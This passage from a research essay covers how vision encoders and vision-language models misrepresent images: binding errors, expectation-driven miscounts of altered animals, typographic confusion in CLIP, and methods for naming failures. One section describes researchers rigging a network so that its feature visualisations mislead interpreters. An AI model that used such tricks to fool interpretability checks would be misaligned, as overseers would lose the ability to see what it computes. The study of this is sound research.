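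They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example whether a dog is facing left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would earn 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini beat that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine patterns, such as orientation, number and viewpoint, and tested CLIP and similar encoders without a language model to see whether the errors came from the encoder. The original CLIP, with 428 million parameters, matched both pictures to their descriptions in 19% of pairs. A version with five billion parameters did so in 33%, and the best of the ten encoders in 39%. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, although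 nine patterns are few for a correlation.

Suppose an encoder produced the same state for a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The state could be accurate if it meant only "a dog", but it would be too broad to answer which way the dog is facing. The language model would have to choose "left" or "right" without evidence. Half of its answers would be false, and these would be forced errors, even though nothing in the encoder was false.

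However, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, which leaves plenty of room to encode which way a dog is facing. The cosines also compared CLIP's single summary of each picture, whereas LLaVA receives separate numbers for each patch. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three models built on CLIP and found that the language model can readily use the semantic information in CLIP's encodings. They also think a language model can make up for some of an encoder's weaknesses.

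Changing the encoder is a more direct test. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features with CLIP's in a LLaVA model, its answers about visual details improved as DINOv2's share increased, up to about three-quarters. The encoder was therefore one source of the errors, but adding DINOv2's features also made the model worse at following instructions.

### Information that the language model does not use

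In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders. They connected each of four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5, and trained only the connectors, leaving the encoders unchanged. They then tested both the encoders and the whole models on six tasks. In one task, a picture has a marked point and a second picture has four lettered points. The right answer is the letter of the matching point. To test the encoder, they picked the lettered patch whose features were most similar to those of the marked patch. To test the whole model, they asked it the question in words. They also asked the same questions with a blank picture.

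These are the results with DINOv2 as the encoder:

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one point across two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match the same part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Say which of two pictures shares a style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |

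The whole model did little better with the picture than without it, and sometimes worse. Fu and colleagues found that the connector and the language model's layers mostly preserved the information, although for some tasks it declined sharply in the last layer. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but it didn't produce the best whole model on any of them. A better encoder may therefore improve the answers less than Tong and colleagues' mixtures suggest.

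The comparison favors the encoder, because the researchers knew which patches to compare and compared them directly, while the language model had to find the marked points and interpret the question. To check whether the wording was the obstacle, Fu and colleagues added trainable vectors to the question and tuned them on 1,000 examples, which helped only slightly. They also retrained each part of the model in turn on 5,000 examples, changing the same number of parameters each time. Retraining the language model helped most, and it began to use the marked points more.

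In the classification above, this is unused content, though on Harding's criteria the information wouldn't count as a representation until later layers used it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Its method improved accuracy without training by masking the input to highlight the regions that the deeper layers already attended to. The improvement is good evidence that the models had the relevant information, since the method relies on their own attention to find it.

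A model may identify an object correctly but still get a fact about it wrong. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues point out in *Too Late to Recall* that answering a factual question about a picture takes two steps. The model has to form a representation of the thing shown, then recall facts about it. Many vision-language models recall facts less well from pictures than the language models inside them recall facts from text. If the representation is complete only in late layers, it may come after the layers that would normally recall the fact. The model could then give the wrong construction date for a tower that it represented accurately but too late.

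### Properties joined to the wrong objects

A model can also represent every property in a scene and combine them wrongly. Let *r*, *b*, *s* and *c* be the vectors for red, blue, square and circle, and suppose that a layer adds the vectors for everything in the picture. A red square with a blue circle gives (*r* + *s*) + (*b* + *c*), and a blue square with a red circle gives (*b* + *s*) + (*r* + *c*). These sums are equal, so later layers couldn't distinguish the two pictures. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of keeping track of which properties belong together the binding problem.

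Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models could always tell whether there was a green circle among red ones, even with 50 objects in the picture. With five objects, they were about 90% accurate at finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts, which requires joining a colour to a shape. They were much less accurate with more objects. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer quickly.

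In another task, the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects that could lead a model to combine features wrongly. For example, a model that sees a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. The more of these sets a scene contained, the more errors the models made. Showing pairs of objects in separate pictures raised GPT-4V's accuracy at listing all the features in a puzzle from 85% to 100%, as one would expect if the objects had been interfering with each other.

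Campbell and colleagues take these binding errors as evidence that the models represent colours and shapes separately. With eight colours and eight shapes, a model that did so would need only 16 states, but it could combine them wrongly. A model with a dedicated state for each of the 64 combinations would have nothing to mix up. If the models do represent colours and shapes separately, the states for "yellow" and "X" can both be correct while the model misrepresents the scene as a whole. The four models were closed, so the researchers had to infer this from the models' answers.

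In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models keep track of objects with spatial indices, which work somewhat like labels for places and do not depend on what is there. If "red" and "square" share one index and "blue" and "circle" another, the sums above are no longer equal. Assouel and colleagues traced binding errors directly to failures of these indices. The false state in a binding error may therefore be one that represents which features belong together, rather than one that represents a colour or a shape. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of this information an encoder contains, which would help show whether the indices fail because the encoder never supplied it.

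### The horse with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, scored perfectly on a check with unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they counted the legs correctly only 2% of the time and gave the animal's usual number 94% of the time. People who saw an altered picture for two seconds were right 94% of the time.

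To find out where the extra leg disappeared, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The table sets their results against the ways in which the error could have begun:

| Stage | How the error could begin there | Kind of failure | What would show it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | It produces the same state for four legs and five | Content too broad, then a forced error | No probe separates the pictures | Probe 95.3% correct |
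| Connector | The difference disappears in conversion | Content too broad, then a forced error | A probe works before the connector but not after | Probe 91.2% correct |
| Language model, tracking the legs | It merges two legs, or joins one to something else | Binding error | The error stops when little else is in the picture | Answers 42.0% correct when the picture showed only the lower half of the animal |
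| Language model, choosing the answer | It answers "four" because the animal is a horse | Unused content and a stand-in property | A probe works in the last layer, but the answer does not follow it | Probe 89.1% correct, answers 49.7% |

The last row fits best. The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, even though a probe on its last layer could usually detect that there were five. One state accurately represented the animal as a horse, but the language model apparently used it as if it represented the number of legs.

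Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The pictures with an extra leg had been edited, so the probes may have responded partly to traces of the editing. LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, was also poor at counting to five even when it should have had no strong expectation of the answer. When Vo and colleagues showed it four or five plain rectangles, it was right only 65.5% of the time.

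Evidence from larger models also suggests that false descriptions arise from expectation. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, with reasoning turned off, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a normal picture and an altered version with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and in 77% of the errors the model gave the usual number. If the models had only been bad at counting, their errors should have been more varied.

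Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the expectation. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name wasn't responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal from the picture was partly responsible. Blurring can't prevent recognition completely, because a leg often shows what kind of animal it belongs to. The models also attended less to the relevant parts when they gave the usual number, and increasing that attention reduced the bias. Since increasing attention doesn't change the encoder's states and only makes later layers use them more, the improvement suggests that those states were already accurate.

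It might even be reasonable for a model to answer "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged horse in a picture has. Suppose that one horse picture in a million shows five legs, and that the evidence from the encoder favours five over four by 19 to 1, roughly what a probe with 95% accuracy would give. The chance that the horse has five legs is then only about one in 50,000. Given what is usual in training data, "four" is the better answer, although it is false of this picture.

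If the models reasoned like this, a warning should change their answers. Someone with the same evidence who knew that one picture in ten had an extra leg should put the chance of five legs at about 68%. But when Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered, accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. The models seem to give the picture too little weight even when warned that it may have been altered.

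### Illusions that are not there

Expectation can also produce true sentences for the wrong reason. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues asked their five models about six classic illusions, and about altered versions that reverse the correct answer, for example by making the two circles differ in size. The models were right about 78% of the originals but only 24% of the altered versions. GPT-4.1 scored 92% and 5%. It would be odd to credit it with representing the originals correctly, since it gave much the same answers when the images changed.

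*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found that many models report illusions in pictures that contain none. The pictures included lines that really are crooked and ordinary ducks unrelated to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) confirms that many models keep the same answer when an edit to the picture should reverse it.

These failures are almost the opposite of human illusions. A person who looks at the Ebbinghaus figure sees the equal central circles as unequal, and may still do so after measuring them, because their visual system misrepresents the sizes. A model that calls unequal circles equal may have recognised the kind of picture and given the answer that usually goes with it, without misrepresenting the circles' sizes at any stage. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the sizes of the circles, as Vo and colleagues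 did for legs.

### Words in the picture

Written words can similarly lead a model to misidentify an object. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in many forms, including photographs, drawings and the written name. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI attributes this weakness to the neurons' abstraction, since they do not distinguish a literal instance of a concept from a symbol for it.

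Whether this is a misrepresentation depends on what the neuron means. It was false of the meerkat if it means "there is an iPod here", but true if it means "this has something to do with iPods". On the second reading, the error began when someone used CLIP to name objects. That reading fits CLIP's training on captions better, since a caption for this picture might well have mentioned iPods. Kauffmann and colleagues' repair of their truck classifier suggests that the two kinds of evidence can be at least partly separated in CLIP.

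Even an accurate label can mislead a vision-language model. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name, such as "Ebbinghaus illusion", above each picture, average accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. The label apparently strengthened the expectation that was already causing the errors, rather than replacing one object with another.

### Scores of newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 have improved unevenly on altered pictures. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and found that it could count the pieces on altered chessboards 85% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for the original five models. But it was right about only 5% of the animals with an extra leg. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar contrast between subjects, and the table includes its results for counting and for industrial pictures:

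| Test | Respondent | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, all tasks | Five models, average | 100% | 17.1% |
| Vo and colleagues, all tasks | GPT-5 | – | 30.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, industry | GPT-5 | 72.6% | 85.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
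| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The tests differ too much to compare their scores directly. For instance, Alzahrani and colleagues' main test offers four answers, so guessing would earn about 25%. They tested two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and neither is its maker's newest. Both did worse on altered pictures than two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

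In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones from the same family. Alzahrani and colleagues found the reverse in every open family they tested except Gemma-3. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. All the models also did worse with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of pictures with a part removed, but for no more than 36% of those with a part added.

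By 2024, the best models rarely made binding errors in simple scenes. In Campbell and colleagues' puzzles, which showed three pairs of objects, Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified every object's features correctly without needing separate pictures.

### A false representation or a likely sentence?

When a vision-language model wrongly says that a pictured horse has four legs, it might do so only because pre-training favours likely text and "four" is a likely continuation of a question about a horse's legs. In that case, no state of the model would represent this particular horse as having four legs. Alternatively, the model might represent the horse as four-legged and answer accordingly.

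If a model represents an altered horse as four-legged, that should affect its answers to more than one question. Vo and colleagues showed their models each altered animal beside the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models wrongly answered yes 88% of the time. A false representation of the altered animal would explain this, but so would a general tendency to give the expected answer.

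o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, provides somewhat better evidence. When Vo and colleagues gave it correctly labelled pictures of five-legged animals as examples, it sometimes treated the labels as doubtful. It seems to have used the usual number of legs as a premise and rejected evidence that conflicted with it. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its answers. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites several studies in which models' explanations left out cues that had influenced their answers.

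Other results make it hard to attribute a settled false representation to the model. Molmo-72B, an open model that can mark objects in a picture, counted the legs correctly for 49% of the altered animals overall, but for 90% of those whose legs it marked first. The model selected which pictures to mark, so those may have been easier. Still, if it had represented the animals as having the usual number of legs, it would probably have marked that number. It seems more likely that the model had usable information about each leg but often didn't use it when asked directly for the count.

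The case that a false description is merely a likely sentence is strongest when the picture makes no difference. Fu and colleagues' models chose each lettered answer about as often with a blank picture as with a real one. *A Heart Means Recursion* also cites 2026 work in which models described images that nobody had given them. Such a description can be fluent and detailed, but there is no particular picture for it to misrepresent.

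## How are representational failures found and named, and do the names predict new errors?

The invented network's failure on cows at dusk is easy to find because its test set records the light as well as the animal. Real test sets usually record only the label, so a researcher with a few thousand misclassified photographs has to work out what they have in common, or which internal states led to them. Several methods now automate part of this work, typically producing a short name for the failure, such as "cows at dusk" or "red background".

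A name can fit all the known errors and still give no information about the network. Suppose a network mislabels 89 of the 1,000 cows in a test set, and 71 of those 89 are standing by a fence. "Cows by a fence" then describes 80% of the errors. But if 800 of the 1,000 cows are standing by a fence, the network mislabels 8.9% of them, which is also its error rate for cows in general. To rule this out, researchers have to use the name to predict errors on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

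### Grouping errors and captioning the groups

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues developed an early automatic method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022). They run a trained classifier on photographs it has not seen and mark each answer right or wrong. They then encode the photographs with CLIP, which turns images and sentences into vectors in the same space. For each class, they train a second, linear classifier to separate the photographs the first classifier got right from those it got wrong. The second classifier's weights, *w*, give a direction in CLIP's space from typical errors to typical successes.

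To put the direction into words, they take a general caption *r*, such as "a photo of a cow", and a list of more specific captions *c*, such as "a photo of a cow at dusk". They rank the specific captions by

$$w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

Subtracting *r* leaves only what the extra words add, and the caption with the lowest score is used as the name of the failure. Jain and colleagues also check how well the second classifier predicts errors on photographs it was not trained on, because there may be no failure worth naming. If it predicts them poorly, the errors have no simple pattern in CLIP's space.

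They first tested the method on faults they had created. The dataset CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes with five kinds of thing in each, and they removed most of the training photographs of one kind per class, for example beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method ranked the caption for the depleted kind first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. Random ranking of the five captions would put it first 20% of the time.

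For a dataset without planted faults, the method named failures with captions such as "a white cat on grass". The network was less accurate on the test photographs closest to these captions, and on new images that a generator made from the failure directions. The new images are the better test, because CLIP itself selected the test photographs. But these results are averages over classes, so they don't show how many individual names correctly predicted errors.

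These directions lie in CLIP's space, not the failing network's. Jain and colleagues avoided the network's own activations partly because a network can memorise its unusual training photographs and then process similar new ones quite differently. The resulting name is therefore a statistical description of where the network fails. It doesn't show whether any of the network's states represented a white cat as something else.

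It can also leave the cause uncertain. In one collection of chest x-rays, 38% of those without a build-up of fluid had been taken from front to back, compared with 60% of those that the method flagged as likely errors. Such x-rays are usually less clear, and hospitals tend to use them for patients too ill to stand. The network could have been responding to the position, the blur or other signs of illness.

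People have similar difficulties when they name the groups themselves. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people some groups of photographs in which an object detector had missed something. Two methods like Jain and colleagues' had chosen some of the groups, and others were random samples of errors. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where the detector did badly. For each hypothesis, the researchers found up to 40 matching photographs and checked whether the detector was less accurate on them than on the object in general.

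Participants' hypotheses were correct more often for groups from the two methods than for random groups, but they were still sometimes wrong. There was no significant association between how many photographs in a group fitted a hypothesis and whether it was correct. A description can fit nearly every error in a group without picking out photographs on which the model does worse. Different people also often gave the same group different names.

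*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck et al., 2026) extended this approach to vision-language models, which can make any mistake that a sentence can express. Symbal splits the captions in a dataset into sentences, groups sentences with similar meanings, and uses another model to find the group that fits its pictures worst. It then groups those pictures to find what they share. The output pairs the error with the shared feature, such as a false mention of a handbag with the presence of a bus.

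Varma and colleagues planted a known error of this kind in each of 420 datasets. When allowed five guesses for each part, Symbal identified both the false statement and the visual feature that went with it in 63.8% of the datasets, compared with 17.1% for the best language model that received a sample of the data directly. Symbal identified the false statement more often than the visual feature, at 94.2% versus 69.7% for ordinary photographs and 75.0% versus 36.7% for chest x-rays.

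The evidence from real models is weaker. When a picture contained a bus, LLaVA-1.5 was 3.1 times as likely to mention a handbag that wasn't there. But Varma and colleagues calculated this from the same pictures in which Symbal had found the pattern, and used the same model to judge which statements were false. In a popular set of training captions, false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as likely when the picture contained a table, which is unsurprising, since a caption is unlikely to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. These ratios confirm that the associations exist in the data, but nobody has used the names to predict errors in new pictures.

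### Labelling the units inside a network

Researchers can use a name for an internal state to make a different kind of prediction. If they know what activates a unit and which answer the unit supports, they can predict that adding that thing to a picture will push the model towards that answer.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, such as corridors and bakeries. For each unit, they marked the regions of the test images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with regions that people had already labelled with some of 1,105 concepts. If *M* is the set of regions that activate the unit and *C* is the set of regions that show a concept, the score is the intersection over union,

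$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

which is 1 if the two sets are the same. Earlier researchers had given each unit the single concept with the highest score. Mu and Andreas also searched for combinations of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT.

If the score were applied to whole photographs from the farm, "horse" would score 950 ÷ 1,089, or 0.87, as a label for H. "Horse OR (cow AND dusk)" would score 1,030 ÷ 1,109, or 0.93, so the search would rank it higher. This score, like any measure that rewards fit, can't also identify the unit's errors.

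In the real network, combinations raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which still means that the label and the unit agree, on average, on less than a tenth of the area that either of them covers. One unit previously labeled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of things, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

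The labels still led to some surprising predictions. One unit that supported the answer "clean room" also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit supported "swimming hole" and responded to water that was not blue. Recolouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in this network and several others, while the igloo worked only in the network that Mu and Andreas had examined.

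They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked fairly reliably unless it was too small, but the cradle that made the network classify a street as a "fire escape" worked less reliably. They present these as examples and don't report how often such predictions succeed across all the units. They warn against treating a label as causal proof that the network encodes a concept. A pasted igloo changes the activations of many units, so a changed answer doesn't show that the labelled unit was responsible.

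These labels are also limited because they depend only on a unit's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) proposed labelling several ranges of activation instead. This could matter for H, because a horse that gives B = 0.9 and P = 0.1 produces an activation of 1.0, while the cow at dusk produces 0.8. A label based on the highest activations might be just "horse", which would not predict the error.

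### Components from sparse autoencoders

Because many units respond to several things, researchers now often label directions in activation space instead. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. It rewrites each vector of activations as

$$x = \sum_j a_j v_j + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v_j$ is the direction of component *j*, $a_j$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. There are 30,000 components, but no more than 64 are active for any one image. To label a component, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate it most and choose the closest match from a list of names.

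They then estimate how much each component contributes to a particular answer. If *y* is the score for a match between the image and a text such as "crane", the contribution of component *j* is

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

For example, if a component has an activation of 2 and the score rises by 0.05 for each unit of activation, its contribution is about 0.1. In a test of these estimates, switching off components in order of contribution lowered the score faster than following any other ranking tried.

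Dreyer and colleagues flagged a component of CLIP as suspicious when its contribution to an answer was more than three standard deviations above its average for real examples of that class. They inspected the flagged cases by hand and found over 220 failures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat". Others came from writing in the image or from visual shortcuts. They then measured how badly several versions of CLIP handled these cases, but they used the same images in which they had found the failures, so the results don't show that the names predict new errors.

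They tested one name by changing images. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the activations of a medical version of CLIP. A component named "red hue" contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma". If the name is right, reddening the photographs should push the classifier towards that answer, and it did. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. When they trained a new classifier with random changes along the red direction, reddening lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points.

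This is good evidence about what affects the classifier, but "red hue" may still be too vague a description of what the component represents. In the new classifier, it counted slightly towards melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this would be correct if the component responded to redness in the lesion, whereas the original shortcut was redness in the background. Most of the other components are harder to name because the images that activate them most have little visible in common.

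### Agents that test their own hypotheses

The methods described so far find a name first and test it afterwards, if at all. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, made the test part of the search. Their agent runs on a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and can write code, generate and edit images, and get a vision model's scores for them. For a vase detector, it might suggest that the detector relies on flowers, then generate images of vases with and without flowers. If the two sets get scores that are too similar, the agent looks for another explanation and starts a new round. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

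Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with planted weaknesses so that they would know the right answers. Each combined an ordinary object detector with a second model that lowered the score unless some attribute was present, such as a beach behind a bird. They tested each description of a weakness on 20 newly generated images, ten that should score high if the description was right and ten that should score low. The agent's descriptions predicted the results more accurately with each round and came close to the accuracy of the true descriptions. They were also more accurate than those of similar agents that did not revise their conclusions.

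The agent also tested widely used models and found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, a detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, but the agent's descriptions of them predicted the scores of new images.

The image generator's biases can limit a test on generated images. Li and colleagues' generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", so its pictures could hardly distinguish a detector of ties from a detector of men with ties. When they deliberately made the generator favour men, the agent still identified a detector's reliance on men, but it needed more rounds. The agent also did worse on planted weaknesses that contradicted stereotypes, perhaps because the language model was less likely to suggest them.

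### Pictures that mislead

Researchers often name a unit by looking at its feature visualisation, an image optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that these images can be unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. They gave a network a small circuit that detected whether its input was a photograph or a visualisation. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make the visualisation of every unit in the last layer show the Mona Lisa. Replacing the whole layer's visualisations lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%.

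That was deliberate sabotage, but they found a related problem in an ordinary network. A visualisation for the class "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, however, its activations were about as dissimilar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in later layers.

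Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the technique can remove the problem completely. A visualisation shows roughly which input makes a unit respond most strongly. For almost any unit, another possible unit has the same maximum and minimum but behaves differently in between. Someone who knows nothing else about the unit therefore can't reliably predict even whether its response to a new photograph will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. For example, you couldn't tell from a picture of H's ideal horse how H responds to a cow at dusk. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

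### Lists that leave out the right name

Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, concludes that our ability to identify concepts in networks is "severely limited", for reasons that go beyond any one technique. A method that chooses the best label from a fixed list may choose badly because the right label isn't on the list. Philosophers of science call this the problem of the bad lot. For example, one of Mu and Andreas's units seemed to respond to vertical rails, but their dataset had no label for rails, so the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A reader might easily think the unit represents three unrelated things.

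A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because examples never fully determine a meaning. Räz points out that a region containing an aeroplane also contains a tube with wings. [Quine had made a similar argument about translating an unfamiliar language.] Defining a concept by collecting new examples of it has the same problem, because those examples will also fit more than one description.

Like Buckner, Räz suggests combining methods with different weaknesses. He also recommends testing the methods on artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as for the final classes. Li and colleagues' planted weaknesses serve a similar purpose, but they test whether a method can explain a model's scores rather than whether it can identify the content of a state.

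### Similarity depends on the measure

Another approach avoids names and compares patterns of activation. If a network's response to the dusk cow is closer to its responses to horses than to its responses to other cows, perhaps it represented the cow as a horse. But "closer" has more than one meaning. Suppose that three units respond as follows:

| Photograph | Activations | Correlation with the horse | Euclidean distance from the horse |
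|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (3, 6, 9) | 1 | 0 |
| Cow at dusk | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 7.5 |
| Cow in daylight | (7, 6, 5) | −1 | 5.7 |

When the activity patterns are compared by correlation, the dusk cow's pattern matches the horse's, though it is weaker, and the daylight cow's is the opposite. The daylight cow is closer to the horse when the patterns are compared by distance. Which measure matters depends on whether later layers respond to the relative activity of the units or to its strength.

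Grujičić raises this problem for comparisons between networks and brains in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Neuroscientists often measure how much a network's responses to each pair of pictures differ, do the same for a brain, and check whether the two sets of differences match. Grujičić argues that two ways of measuring these differences, correlation and Euclidean distance, pick out different mechanisms, and that researchers have no agreed way to tell which is relevant to recognising objects. A good match therefore doesn't show that the network and the brain recognise objects in the same way. Similarly, a match between the dusk cow and a horse doesn't show that later layers treat them alike.

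### Two contents, or one content misapplied?

One of these methods might find a unit that responds to horses and to cows at dusk. On Wentworth's distinction, the unit may be polysemantic, with two contents, or it may have the single content "horse" and misrepresent the cows as horses. Superposition gives some reason to expect polysemantic units.

Methods for naming units tend to favour either one content or several. A search for logical formulas favours several, because it rewards fit. Li and colleagues' agent tends to report one. They planted two attributes in each detector, and the agent found both in four out of five detectors that required both, but in only one out of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. One detector preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, but the agent reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural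 settings. A single name from such an agent is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one content.

Better evidence would come from experiments on which the two readings disagree:

| Experiment | If H has one content, "horse" | If H has two contents, "horse" and "cow at dusk" |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cow's patches visible at dusk | H responds less | H still responds |
| Trace what activates H | Horses and dusk cows activate it through the same earlier units | They activate it through different earlier units |
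| Trace what H does to the output | It supports "horse" in both cases | Its effect depends on other units that tell the two cases apart |
| Retrain the network without cows at dusk | H still fires on them | H mostly stops firing on them |

Reflective paint on the cow's patches would be more useful in the first experiment than a floodlight, because H should switch off on either reading once it is no longer dark. If the paint raised P from 0.1 to 0.6, the sum for H would be 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 − 0.5, or −0.7, and H would be zero. A unit for cows at dusk should not switch off because the cow has become easier to recognise.

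The next two experiments would also be evidence for a single content, because both animals activate H through B and P, and H can only raise the horse score. Showing that this content is "horse" rather than "plain coat" would require a further test, such as a brown cow in daylight. None of the four experiments can determine whether the contractor's labels or the designer's aim is the standard for correctness.

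The unit that responded to both clean rooms and igloos is harder to interpret. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor produced the answer "clean room", so the last layer did not distinguish the two in that picture. This could mean that the unit has one broad content, such as a bright white enclosure. But the last layer adds up evidence from 512 units, and it might normally use units that respond to snow or sky, which the corridor lacks, to tell an igloo from a clean room. One could test this by pasting in the snow as well and checking whether those units now outweigh the first unit's support for "clean room".

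## What do mechanistic descriptions capture that content descriptions miss, and the reverse?

Methods that name a model's internal states do so by identifying what the states respond to in the images. Sometimes the cause of an error is not a response to anything in the images, and any name these methods give it will be wrong.

### A blind spot made of zeros

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a small but visible light in one frame of a car's video and missed it in the next. The main difference was that the car had moved forward, which shifted the light slightly up or down in the picture.

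Each layer of the detector slides small filters over the previous layer's output. A filter centred on the edge would extend past it, so the software surrounds the output with a border of zeros, known as padding. To see what the padding did by itself, Alsallakh and colleagues gave the network an input of all zeros. The activations were uniform in the first layer and differed slightly along the borders in the second. In later layers, these differences grew into lines that reached well into the picture. In a band near the top, they raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light".

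A real traffic light inside the band scored only 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When the whole scene was moved up or down so that the light left the band, the detector found it easily.

The description "the detector represented the light as background" would be just as true of a light too faint to detect, and it gives no reason to expect the light to reappear when the scene moves a little. The lines also appear when there is no scene, so they don't represent anything in a scene. They are more like Buckner's artefacts, regular products of the instrument.

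The mechanism also suggests repairing the detector by filling the border with a mirror image of the nearby activations instead of zeros. With this change, the detector could find lights in the old blind spot. Retraining it with mirror padding raised its average precision, which reflects both missed lights and false alarms, from 49.6% to 57% on one standard criterion.

Ordinary classifiers have a related flaw that comes from the size of their input. Many layers shrink their input by moving a filter two positions at a time. Suppose a row has 224 positions and is padded with a zero at each end, for a total of 226. A filter three positions wide covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, and so on up to 223 to 225. It never reaches the zero at position 226, so during training it covers zeros on the left but not on the right, and its weights become lopsided. If the row has 225 positions, the padded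 row has 227, and the filter's last step covers 225 to 227, which includes the zero on the right.

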